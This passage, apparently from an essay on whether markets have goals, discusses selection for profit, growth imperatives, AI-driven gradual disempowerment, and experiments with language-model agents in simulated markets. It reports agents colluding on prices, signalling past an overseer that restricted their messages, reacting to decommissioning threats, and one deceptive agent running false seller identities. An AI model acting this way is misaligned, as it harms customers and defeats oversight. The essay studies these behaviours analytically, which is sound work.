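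Cooperation among AI agents is therefore weak evidence of a common goal. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied language-model agents that each had their own task but could use the same store of information, which nobody had described to them as shared. In runs where a list showed an agent another agent's entry, the agent went on to read something another agent had written in 213 of 215 runs of one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 runs of another. The agents sometimes succeeded jointly, and only through this store, but the study did not establish that they intended to coordinate. A shared store can connect agents without giving them a common purpose, much as a price connects traders.

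A market of AI agents might still produce group agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that highly capable AI agents could form coherent group agents in List and Pettit's sense, such as fully automated corporations, either by design or through the market for AI services. If specialization is more efficient, the specialists will need to coordinate. The paper leaves open how much a collective of identical language models would gain by working together. But a corporation that forms within a market is distinct from that market, as human firms are, and may have goals even if the market has none.

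The market itself would have a goal in Pettit's sense only if the commitment extended to agents on both sides of the trade. Suppose the agents for the factories and for their customers all shared the goal of maximizing the total gain, counting the neighbours' losses. When the filters failed, the agents would cut output from 40 barrels to 20, even if no price had changed. Efficiency would then be a goal of the group. But the agents would no longer be bargaining for separate principals, and Hayek would have called their arrangement an organization rather than a catallaxy.

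## Selection for profit, and whether market economies pursue growth

The owners of the paint factories need not care whether the market clears, but they have to cover their costs, because a factory that keeps losing money eventually closes. Competition therefore affects which firms exist as well as what they charge. Some economists have concluded that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they were maximizing profit, whatever their owners want. Similar reasoning might show that a market economy pursues growth even though nobody in it values growth.

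### Profit without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that "maximize profit" is useless advice when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has less risk of ruin, the question of which one maximizes profit has no answer. He proposed looking at results instead of motives. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whether their managers were clever, stupid or lucky.

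In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though the travellers did not know. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer says this has no effect on how many people he hires. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm will still eventually use less labour.

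Alchian held that a firm can survive without maximizing profit. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, which may all be badly run, and it may also have been lucky. He borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started.

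In 1953, Milton Friedman claimed that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms maximize profit (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). On his view, economists could keep using the hypothesis without believing that managers calculate how to maximize profit, because firms that behaved very differently would not last.

### Winter's objections

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an industry in which firms grow or shrink. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter 2016), he recalls finding that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

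Winter and Richard Nelson later pointed out that the most profitable way of running a firm may change with market conditions, which selection itself alters. Suppose some bakers always make cakes and others always make bread. While cakes are scarce, the cake bakers earn more and expand, which lowers the price of cakes until bread is more profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that such an industry may never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

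Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* argues that profit maximizers can also lose to spiteful rivals when there are only a few firms. The two owners of mineral springs each earned $16 by bringing four crates to market. If one brings six instead, the price falls to $2, so she earns $12 and her rival earns $8. She gives up $4 to cost her rival $8, which may help her survive if the weaker firm has to close.

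Even a firm that serves its owners perfectly may not last. Blume and Easley describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm keeps a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Suppose that each year a firm has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. If its owners withdraw everything above $5 million, five bad years in a row will ruin it, and such a run will eventually come. If it starts with $5 million and they never withdraw anything, the chance that it ever fails is only about 13%, so selection in this example favours the firm that never pays its owners.

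### Selection for growth

Wealth can also shift towards people who save more, even if they are no better at making money. Blume and Easley describe markets where some investors are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational investors respond by consuming more now and saving less, and so lose their share of the wealth to the optimists.

Suppose, for example, that an economy has $100 of capital, which always earns 10% a year. Half of it belongs to firms that reinvest 90% of their profits (the savers), and half to firms that reinvest 50% (the spenders). Both pay the rest to their owners, who spend it on themselves. The savers' capital grows by 9% a year and the spenders' by 5%.

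| Year | Savers' capital | Spenders' capital | Savers' share | Growth rate of all capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | 50% | 7.0% |
| 25 | $431 | $169 | 72% | 7.9% |
| 50 | $3,718 | $573 | 87% | 8.5% |

The economy's growth rate rises although no firm has changed its behaviour, and nobody has to value growth for this to happen. The savers' managers may reinvest out of habit, or because they dislike paying dividends. If a tax moved some of the savers' capital to the spenders, the growth rate would fall and then climb back towards 9%, so in this model the growth rate is a regulated state. But nothing steers the economy towards the fastest possible growth. Firms that reinvested everything would grow by 10% a year, but the economy doesn't approach that rate because it has no such firms.

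The result also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is constant returns, meaning that each extra dollar of capital earns as much as the last. With a fixed number of bakers, the thousandth oven will probably earn less than the tenth. The second is that demand keeps up with what the new capital produces. Suppose the rate of profit falls as capital accumulates, and reaches zero when capital is ten times its starting level. Growth then stops, with the savers holding about 77% of the capital. Selection has still favoured the faster-growing firms without keeping the economy as a whole growing.

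### Accumulate or go under

Karl Marx made the stronger claim in *Capital* (1867) that competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist from outside, and compels him to keep expanding his capital just to preserve it. The spenders in the example face no such compulsion. Their capital grows elevenfold, and for the first 43 years their owners receive larger dividends than the savers' owners do.

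Marx's claim needs a further mechanism, such as machinery that only firms that keep investing can afford. Suppose every baker makes a loaf for $3, and then some buy ovens that cut the cost to $2. If the price falls to $2.50, a baker who spent all his profits instead of buying an oven loses 50 cents on every loaf. He has to buy one or close, even if he would rather use his money for something else.

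The idea that markets rule the people who make them is older than Marx. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel described people who each care only about their own ends but depend on everyone else to achieve them. Their arbitrary choices produce the laws that political economists study, and those laws then limit what each person can do. On one interpretation, Hegel thought individuals are subject to these laws much as they would be to an arbitrary ruler, as if the market had a will of its own. The pressure on the baker need not express a ruler's will, because it comes from other bakers who are under the same pressure, but the comparison does capture how helpless he may feel.

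### Does a market economy have to grow?

Economists still disagree about whether growth is a choice or a necessity. *Fear of stagnation?* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2017) reviews the arguments. It defines a growth imperative for a whole economy as a built-in mechanism that makes growth necessary for stability, whatever people want. For a single firm or person, it defines the imperative as outside conditions that force them to expand their economic efforts to avoid ruin.

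An economy can pay interest without growing if lenders spend enough of what they earn, contrary to the popular argument that interest forces growth because borrowers can pay it only by borrowing more. Suppose a bank lends a village $1,000 at 5%, so the villagers owe $50 a year in interest. If the bank's owners spend the $50 in the village shops, the villagers can use the same dollars to pay next year's interest. If the owners hoard the money instead, the original $1,000 will be gone in 20 years. Richters and Siemoneit find the same pattern in more detailed models, including one by Tim Jackson and Peter Victor. An economy without growth can be stable if people spend enough out of their wealth, and the amount they must spend rises with the interest rate.

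Other models rule out a stable economy of this kind. Hans Christoph Binswanger and Mathias Binswanger argued that banks must keep part of their interest income as capital, which drains money from circulation. Richters and Siemoneit object that these models require banks to add to their capital even when their lending is not growing, and give no reason for this. Myron Gordon and Jeffrey Rosenthal argued that profits are so uncertain that a firm which does not plan to grow will go bankrupt. Richters and Siemoneit find their model implausible. Even if it were right about individual firms, new firms could replace the bankrupt ones without the economy growing.

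The Marxian economist Richard Smith defended the maxim "grow or die", and the ecological economist Philip Lawn replied that the real law is "profit or die". Lawn seems right about a firm in a stable industry. A café that takes in $200,000 a year and spends $150,000 can support its owner for decades without opening a second branch. Richters and Siemoneit conclude that new technology can create a growth imperative, but that neither competition nor the wish for profit does so on its own. If a rival café buys a machine that halves its costs, the owner may have to invest too.

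Technology also creates a political reason for growth. If each worker produces 2% more every year and output stays the same, an economy that needs 100 workers today will need only 82 in ten years. Richters and Siemoneit think governments feel compelled to promote growth to avoid the resulting unemployment. But all 100 people could also keep their jobs if the working week fell from 40 hours to about 33. In *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues treat such ties between welfare and growth as dependencies that policy can reduce.

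Slow-growing countries do not settle the question. The think tank Green House (2014) criticizes Jackson for citing research on national economies that grow at different rates, because they all belong to a world economy that may still depend on growth. The Breakthrough Institute's *Does Capitalism Require Endless Growth?* argues that growth will slow anyway, because people's demand for goods levels off once they are rich enough. If so, the assumption that demand keeps up will eventually fail.

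Compulsory investment may also produce less growth than it seems to. In the model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), an AI model's value depends on how far it is ahead of its competitors. When one developer invests, its rivals' models lose value, so all of them have to keep investing just to hold their positions. This closely fits Marx's description of the capitalist, but some of each developer's spending only cancels out what the others have spent.

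### Companies that trade with one another

The arguments for an eventual end to growth mostly rest on the assumptions that machines need workers and that people are the final customers. AI could weaken both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base in which robots extract materials, assemble more robots and build factories, power plants and chips. Returns on additional machines usually fall because there are fewer workers per machine. Such robots would remove that limit, although land and raw materials could still run short.

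In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined where this might lead, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies begin to use software that gives managers better advice and soon does most of their work. Those that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. At first, people receive many cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies do harm. Later, the companies no longer need to please people and use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

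Critch tells the story in several versions, which differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether banks are too slow for the companies or automate themselves. All of them end the same way, because a company that keeps slower human workers loses business to one that does not. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop but advises against treating the process as an agent.

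His simplest example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up. This illustrates robustness, but it could mislead a reader about the companies. The straggler returns because the friends share a goal. A company that falls behind may never catch up, and the others continue because each wants that company's customers. More automation is therefore closer to a regulated state than to a goal. If one company brings back its human managers, its rivals undercut it and the work returns to machines.

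Critch suggests making sure that all the AI agents have strong preferences against harming humanity, and reducing competitive pressure. He thinks these two kinds of remedy complement each other. The savers and spenders example shows why the first remedy may not be enough if it reaches only some companies, since those without scruples could outgrow the rest. But outgrowing them may take a long time. If scrupulous companies reinvest 88% of their profits and the others 90%, the scrupulous ones still hold about 48% of the capital after 50 years.

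### How people could stop mattering to the economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains in more detail how an economy could gradually stop serving human needs without any AI system planning it. According to the paper, about 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore have to please people both to hire them and to sell to them. Someone can buy a coffee, for example, because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too.

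If AI does the work more cheaply, competition pushes companies to replace their employees. People then have less money to spend, so companies gain less by making what people want. Workers also lose the power to strike or to refuse to work for a harmful industry. Expectations can speed this up, since students who think AI will soon do a job have little reason to train for it. AI systems also increasingly choose suppliers and investments. In McAllester's automated economy, which maximizes consumption weighted by price, people without money would likewise have no influence on what the machines make.

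Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The savers and spenders can illustrate both if we suppose that their owners are the only people with any income. At the start, the owners spend $3 of the $10 the firms earn. After 50 years, they spend about $66 of $429, which is 22 times as much, but the share of profits they spend has fallen from 30% to 15%.

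This need not hurt the owners if everything they want is easy to produce. But the amount of land is fixed, and the firms may bid for it too. If the price of land rises 43-fold, as fast as total profits, the owners' spending buys only about half as much land as before, so their loss of relative influence also leaves them with less of something they need.

### Owners, customers and voters

The owners could avoid this by owning the land, or by telling their firms to pay out more. If people own the machines and the machines serve them faithfully, people could keep spending even without wages. So it is puzzling that the shareholders in Critch's story fare so badly. Either their software does not serve them, or each owner accepts the risk because stopping alone would achieve nothing. Dutta and Radner's result suggests a further danger, that companies that pay their owners well may not survive as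 long as companies that keep the money. People who own nothing would still need another source of income.

Some models from 2026 suggest that a shortage of customers would hold automation back less than one might expect. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), several companies make the same amount of one product and sell it at one price, so each receives an equal share of what customers spend. Suppose there are ten companies, and one saves $30,000 by replacing a worker who earns $50,000 with AI that costs $20,000. The worker then spends $40,000 less on the product, but the company that dismissed him bears only a tenth of that loss, or $4,000. It gains $26,000, while the other nine lose $36,000 between them. All ten have the same reason to automate, although together they lose $10,000 for each worker they replace. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds a loop in which falling demand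 reduces companies' profits and makes them automate even faster. In both models, each company's pursuit of profit could reduce the profits of all of them, and weak demand would slow growth without protecting anyone's job.

Workers might also matter as savers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation can pay for its own expansion without savings from wages, a condition it calls breakaway. Suppose machines earn 10% of their value each year before depreciation of 7%, and their owners reinvest half of those earnings. Reinvestment then covers only five of the seven percentage points lost, and other people's savings have to cover the rest. If the machines earned 14%, reinvestment would cover the whole loss, and above 14% the number of machines could grow. Breakaway therefore depends on more than the level of technology, and a highly automated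 economy could still rely on workers' savings.

Another reply relies on law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposal for companies run by AI systems and owned by humans. The owners would have little reason to let an AI system spend the company's assets on its own aims, and people could still vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would remain as effective, because a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens than one that needs their labour and income taxes.

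*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to states funded by oil. It exaggerates by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens are desperately poor, but a government that does not need its citizens' taxes plausibly feels less pressure to serve them. The paper proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The timing matters because the tax alone would not restore that reason. It would make the government more dependent on AI companies, so citizens would also need a secure right to the money.

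Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as social movements, political conflict and people's reactions to the forecasts themselves. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which millions of people lose their incomes and do nothing. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, while companies still need workers, who can strike, and governments still need the taxes those workers pay.

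## Collective outcomes in simulated markets of AI agents

Critch's production web is a story, but researchers have also run experiments with AI agents in simulated markets. For each experiment, we can ask what the researchers told each agent to seek, what quantity the group's outcome comes closest to maximizing, and whether that outcome returns after a disturbance.

### How AI traders differ from human ones

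Hadfield and Koh warn against simply relabelling the traders in existing economic models as AI agents. Even an AI agent's developers cannot determine its goals by inspecting the finished system. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code, and the model then also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. An agent's instructions may therefore be a poor guide to what it pursues.

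Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistakes, which can also distort prices. Suppose 1,000 families each want ten litres of milk a month, and each family's agent orders one litre too many or too few at random. Total demand will usually be within about 60 litres of the correct 10,000. But if every agent orders one litre too many, demand is 1,000 litres too high, and the price rises even though nobody wants more milk. Hadfield and Koh note that mistakes leave prices undistorted only if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

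Agents may also be able to inspect one another's code. Suppose each owner of the two mineral springs uses a program that brings three crates to market if the other program's code is identical to its own, and four otherwise. Each owner earns $18. An owner who switches to any other program faces a rival that brings four crates, and can then earn at most $16. These programs reach the same output as the copies of one model that expected each other to choose alike, but here neither owner can gain by switching.

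Outside simulations, trade between agents is at an early stage. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), Mastercard launched a service in June that lets agents pay each other. In October, Roberts reported in *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026) that many people had begun to send personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, to shop for them. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that this was "a bit of a turning point" and that real adoption was coming soon. In much of this activity, agents still buy from ordinary businesses. EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce*, from late November, distinguishes these purchases from payments between agents, which Mastercard intends for new kinds of frequent, very small transactions.

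### A crash and a flood of false sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which five firms, all run by the same language model, sell one good for 365 days. Each firm pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each buys from the cheapest of three randomly chosen firms. A firm's reward is its own profit. Each firm starts with $500 and leaves the market for good if it runs out of cash.

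Small price cuts are tempting in this market. If all five prices differ and nobody runs out of stock, the cheapest firm makes 60% of the sales, the next 30% and the third 10%. The two most expensive firms sell nothing, even if they charge only a few cents more. A firm that has already paid for its stock may also do better selling it for 90 cents than keeping it. But if every firm sells at such low prices for long, none can cover its costs.

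| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Karten and colleagues ran each market three times, so each percentage is based on only 15 firms. The simulation also makes bankruptcy more likely by taxing 5% of each firm's cash every day. A firm that bought and sold nothing would go bankrupt after 51 days, instead of the 250 days that overheads alone would take to use up its $500.

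The crash does not seem to maximize anything. The sellers lose money as a group, and customers who benefit from the price war later pay the survivors more than three times what the good costs. The market does not recover, because bankrupt firms never return. In a real market, such high prices would probably attract new firms. The crash results from price cuts that each made sense to the firm that made them, so there is no reason to call it a goal of the market.

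Karten and colleagues first instructed firms never to sell below cost. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7%. But when customers could see all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed, whichever model ran them. The cheapest firm then gets every customer, so its rivals can go bankrupt without anyone selling at a loss.

Training worked better. Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on complete runs of the market and scored it on the whole market's health. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Untrained competitors also benefited from the trained firms' steady prices, and 68% of them survived, up from none.

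The price settled near $2, although about $1.33 would have covered the goods and everyone's overheads before the tax on cash. The score reflects bankruptcies, price swings, fraud, market survival and profits, but not whether customers pay low prices. Five firms that secretly agreed on a high, steady price could score very well, so training agents to avoid crashes could also train them to behave like a cartel.

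A second market had 12 sellers of used cars and 12 buyers. A single deceptive agent controlled three, six or nine of the sellers, gave each a different writing style, and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated the sellers, and when a false seller's approval fell below 30%, the software replaced it with a new identity that started at 80%. As the number of false sellers rose from three to nine, buyers' bids fell from ten a round to about six. With nine, the false sellers took 10% to 17% of revenue. Training raised the rate at which a buyer detected false sellers from 88% to 92%, a smaller improvement than in the first market, but the trained buyer maintained its detection rate as the number of false sellers rose from three to about seven.

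The false sellers are all one agent, which the software supplies with new names. This is why they appear to pass Pettit's second test for a group agent, since another seller takes over the fraud whenever buyers drive one out. Their common end is that one agent's goal, so it is not evidence for or against the market having an end of its own.

### Sellers who hold out for more

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated auctions in which five sellers each had a cost of $80 per lot of metal and five buyers each valued a lot at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds and had instructions to maximize its own company's profit.

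In most versions, sellers could send one another messages. In some, a chief executive also warned sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were poor. In others, an overseer read the messages and punished obvious collusion by limiting sellers to five characters per message. A separate language model scored how strongly each seller's reasoning showed an attempt to coordinate. Scores were higher when sellers could send messages, and were very high from the start when the chief executive pressed them for profit.

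The last column of the table is a rough estimate, which comes from dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot.

| Conditions | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
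| Messages, pressure and overseer | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Profits varied so much between sessions that their ranking is uncertain. Still, the sellers were clearly far from maximizing their joint profit, since trading every lot at $90 would have earned them $1,500. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers often earned less when they colluded more. Like the language models in Smith's market, these agents lost trades that would have benefited both sides by haggling over them.

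With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, demand equals supply at any price between $80 and $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but a price of $96 does not by itself show that the sellers suppressed competition. If the pressured sellers came close to maximizing anything, it was their average price, which they knew management was tracking. The researchers had suggested that objective to them, so it did not emerge from the trading.

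The overseer is the closest thing to a disturbance in this experiment. After it restricted the sellers' messages, some still sent single characters, such as a downward arrow. When the chief executive pressured the sellers, the average price was almost the same with or without an overseer. The sellers may have found other ways to coordinate. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that each seller under pressure was reluctant to lower its price, whatever the others did.

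Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated a neighbourhood where ten households with solar panels sell electricity to ten others. The grid buys electricity at 10 cents a unit and sells it at 20 cents, so two neighbours both gain by trading at any price in between. Each household's language model was told to maximize its own gain over future rounds. Over 100 rounds the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents and was still rising at the end.

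Lotfi and colleagues compare this with a price of 15 cents, which divides the gain from trade equally. They describe it as the Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own offer, but it is one of many prices that meet that condition. If every household offers to trade at 17 cents, for example, a buyer who bids less will have to pay the grid 20 cents, and a seller who asks for more will receive only 10.

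As in the ticket market, the price only determines how the buyer and seller split the gain from each trade. The amount traded stayed high, and the seller's share of the 10-cent gain on each unit rose from 4 cents to 8. The total gain therefore stayed close to its maximum while sellers' profit rose towards its own maximum.

Lotfi and colleagues attribute the rise to sellers learning from past prices that buyers will accept more, because the buyers' alternative is to pay the grid 20 cents. But buyers could use the same reasoning to push the price down, since the sellers' alternative is to receive 10 cents. Something else must explain why the price rose, perhaps that the model bargains harder when it plays a seller.

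When the researchers raised both grid prices by 7 cents, the language models adjusted their offers at once and traded about as successfully as before. However, there is no evidence that this market would return to a particular price.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Better evidence that high prices can restore themselves comes from simpler programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied two firms whose programs each chose from 15 prices. Each program used Q-learning, keeping a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given what both firms charged last time. Each table has 3,375 entries, 15 for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often over time.

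After each choice, the program updates one entry. Suppose the entry is $100, but the profit just made plus the program's current estimate of future profit comes to $120. With a learning rate of 15%, the program moves the entry 15% of the way to $120, which makes it $103. The programs took hundreds of thousands of periods or more to learn.

Each program was designed to maximize only its own long-run profit and could not communicate with the other. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit firms make under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit a monopolist that owned both firms would make. The programs averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how they learned.

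Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. In more than 95% of cases, the initial cut was unprofitable. When the programs could not remember past prices, or gave no weight to future profits, they earned only slightly more than ordinary competitors would.

The high prices are therefore a regulated state, but this does not show that joint profit is one too. If the cost of each unit doubled after the programs had stopped experimenting, they would keep returning to the old price, whereas a program designed to maximize joint profit would search for a new one. Lotfi and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simple learning program that they compared with their language models. When grid prices rose, it kept making the offers that had paid well before, and traded much less.

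Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market. They told each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents reached high prices within 300 periods. They earned nearly as much as a monopolist when their instructions repeated the importance of profit, and less when their instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In an August 2026 update, Fish and colleagues found that newer models, such as GPT-5.2, behave similarly.

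The two firms' joint profit is a good candidate for a quantity that a group maximizes although no member has it as an objective. Each agent had instructions to seek one firm's profit, but the outcome was close to the highest joint profit. The owners of the mineral springs, competing in the ordinary way, maximized a potential that neither of them wanted, whereas both firms here have reason to want the joint profit that their agents nearly maximize, and only their customers lose.

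Fish and colleagues multiplied all the money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs. This partly ruled out the possibility that GPT-4 merely favored certain numbers, which would have made the evidence weaker. Profits were high across these scales, which suggests that the agents were responding to the market, although the prompts also mentioned a unit cost and a price ceiling that rose with the scale.

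In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the experiment to four firms, using the cheapest models from four developers, with little or no reasoning. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. Profit is on the same scale as before.

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition, in theory | 1.33 | 0% |
| Monopoly, in theory | 2.05 | 100% |
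| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The mixture of Gemini and Claude came closest to the highest joint profit, so agents don't all have to be copies of one model to reach this outcome. Gemini did most to raise prices in the mixed markets, but its firms earned less than those run by Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. An agent can therefore raise the group's profit while getting a smaller share of it than its rivals.

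*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggests that such outcomes break down more easily. Two language-model agents that cared about future profits charged about 22% more than ordinary competitors would, and three charged 36% more. The markup fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. When one language model faced a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level. Lee's four Claude firms charged 44% more than the competitive price, so the number of sellers cannot be the only factor affecting prices.

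### Collusion or poor trading?

Agents may charge high prices because they are bad at finding better ones. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs restricted output most when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs could not have been punishing one another for selling more, so they had probably failed to learn. Hadfield and Koh describe a related suggestion by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin that programs appear to collude because they explore too little. Making them explore more moves prices towards the competitive level.

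In simulations by Calvano and colleagues with one representative group of settings, each pricing program's choices were the best possible response to the other's in about half of the sessions. On average, the programs lost only about 0.2% by failing to respond perfectly. A program could therefore gain very little by changing its price, because its rival would punish a cut.

Lee's results support the objection more strongly. The GPT firms charged so much that all of them would have earned more by lowering their prices together. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every firm happened to start at a price of 3.00, and the price stayed there. Each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under ordinary competition. In their notes, the agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so what they write is poor evidence that they are colluding successfully.

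Even in the profitable markets, little deterred firms from cutting prices. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini firms responded to a rival's new undercutting with a price cut of their own only about one time in five. Lee calculates that if all four firms charge the monopoly price, one that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 as long as the others don't respond. The high prices seem to last mainly because few agents test whether a lower price would be more profitable.

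Fish and colleagues found weak signs of punishment. With the more profitable instructions, an agent lowered its price by about 10 cents on average in the period after its rival's price fell by a dollar. Because an agent's price also tended to stay close to its previous level, a permanent one-dollar cut by its rival would eventually lower the agent's price by about 20 cents. In this market, if one firm permanently cut its price from the monopoly level of 1.93 to 1.73 and the other followed at that rate, the first firm would earn about 16% more. These averages come from ordinary price changes, and the agents might respond more sharply to a large cut.

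Fish and colleagues also showed that concern about price wars in an agent's notes affects what it charges. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its next price was higher by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. An agent may therefore avoid cutting its price because it expects a punishment that its rival would not carry out.

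Lee cites research by Stephanie Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose after both of two local competitors adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is some evidence from a real market that pricing software doesn't simply charge too much. If each program were just bad at setting prices, we would expect some effect when only one station used it.

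Joint profit may therefore be a maximand in some markets of language-model agents without being a regulated state. The clearest test would be to force one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see whether the others punish it and prices return to their earlier level. If the others don't punish price cuts, one competitor that keeps looking for a more profitable price could bring prices down for customers. Better reasoning may not be enough to produce such a competitor, since GPT-5.2 also kept prices high when Fish and colleagues ran it at high reasoning effort.

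## Purposes that designers and regulators give to a market

When no pricing agent tries a lower price, customers have reason to complain that they pay too much, while the firms that own the agents do well. Anyone who says that customers pay "too much", or that the market has failed, is judging the market by a purpose assigned from outside the trading, such as supplying goods cheaply.

An assigned purpose need not match anything the traders want. A town may license a Saturday market to bring visitors to its centre, while a farmers' union supports the same market to raise farmers' incomes. If the stalls draw crowds but the farmers barely cover their costs, the market succeeds by the town's standard and fails by the union's. Traders may come only to sell their goods, so it is not obvious that an assigned purpose obliges them to do anything.

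### Why efficiency might bind firms that compete for profit

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks that efficiency does bind firms. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), he starts from the fact that competition permits conduct most people would condemn elsewhere. Managers drive hard bargains, dismiss unproductive employees and take customers from their rivals. They owe loyalty to the firm's owners, but their relationship with customers, suppliers and competitors is adversarial. Heath thinks this competition is justified because it moves prices towards levels at which society uses its resources well.

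That justification covers only some ways of making a profit. It covers a factory that finds a cheaper way to make paint using fewer resources, but not one that saves the same amount by removing its filters and letting the pollution harm its neighbours. Heath concludes that managers should not seek profits of the second kind, even when the law allows them. Managers don't have to aim at efficiency, but their strategies must be consistent with it. He compares them to athletes, who try to win rather than to stage a good contest, but may not take steroids to do it.

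Heath can reply that when the stallholder defends undercutting her neighbour by saying that this is how markets work, she relies on the same purpose that makes it wrong to mislabel her cheese. If she rejects that purpose, she loses the defence, and ordinary morality applies to her in full.

Heath proposes five rules:

- Do not exploit market failures, for instance by labelling food "now fat free" when it never contained fat.
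- Obey regulations even when the fine is smaller than the profit from breaking them.
- Do not exploit loopholes.
- Do not copy a rival's misconduct.
- Do not oppose new rules that would correct a market failure, as oil companies did when they fought the ban on leaded petrol.

He admits that competitive pressure would probably stop any company from following all five in the near future. He thinks such pressure may excuse a manager who breaks them, but does not make breaking them permissible.

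The rules are harder to apply when an AI agent runs the business. Heath says managers are usually best placed to know whether a saving reduces costs or shifts them to somebody else. If an agent finds the saving, its manager may see only a higher profit. Either the agent must be able to recognize the difference, or somebody must check its work.

### Objections to Heath

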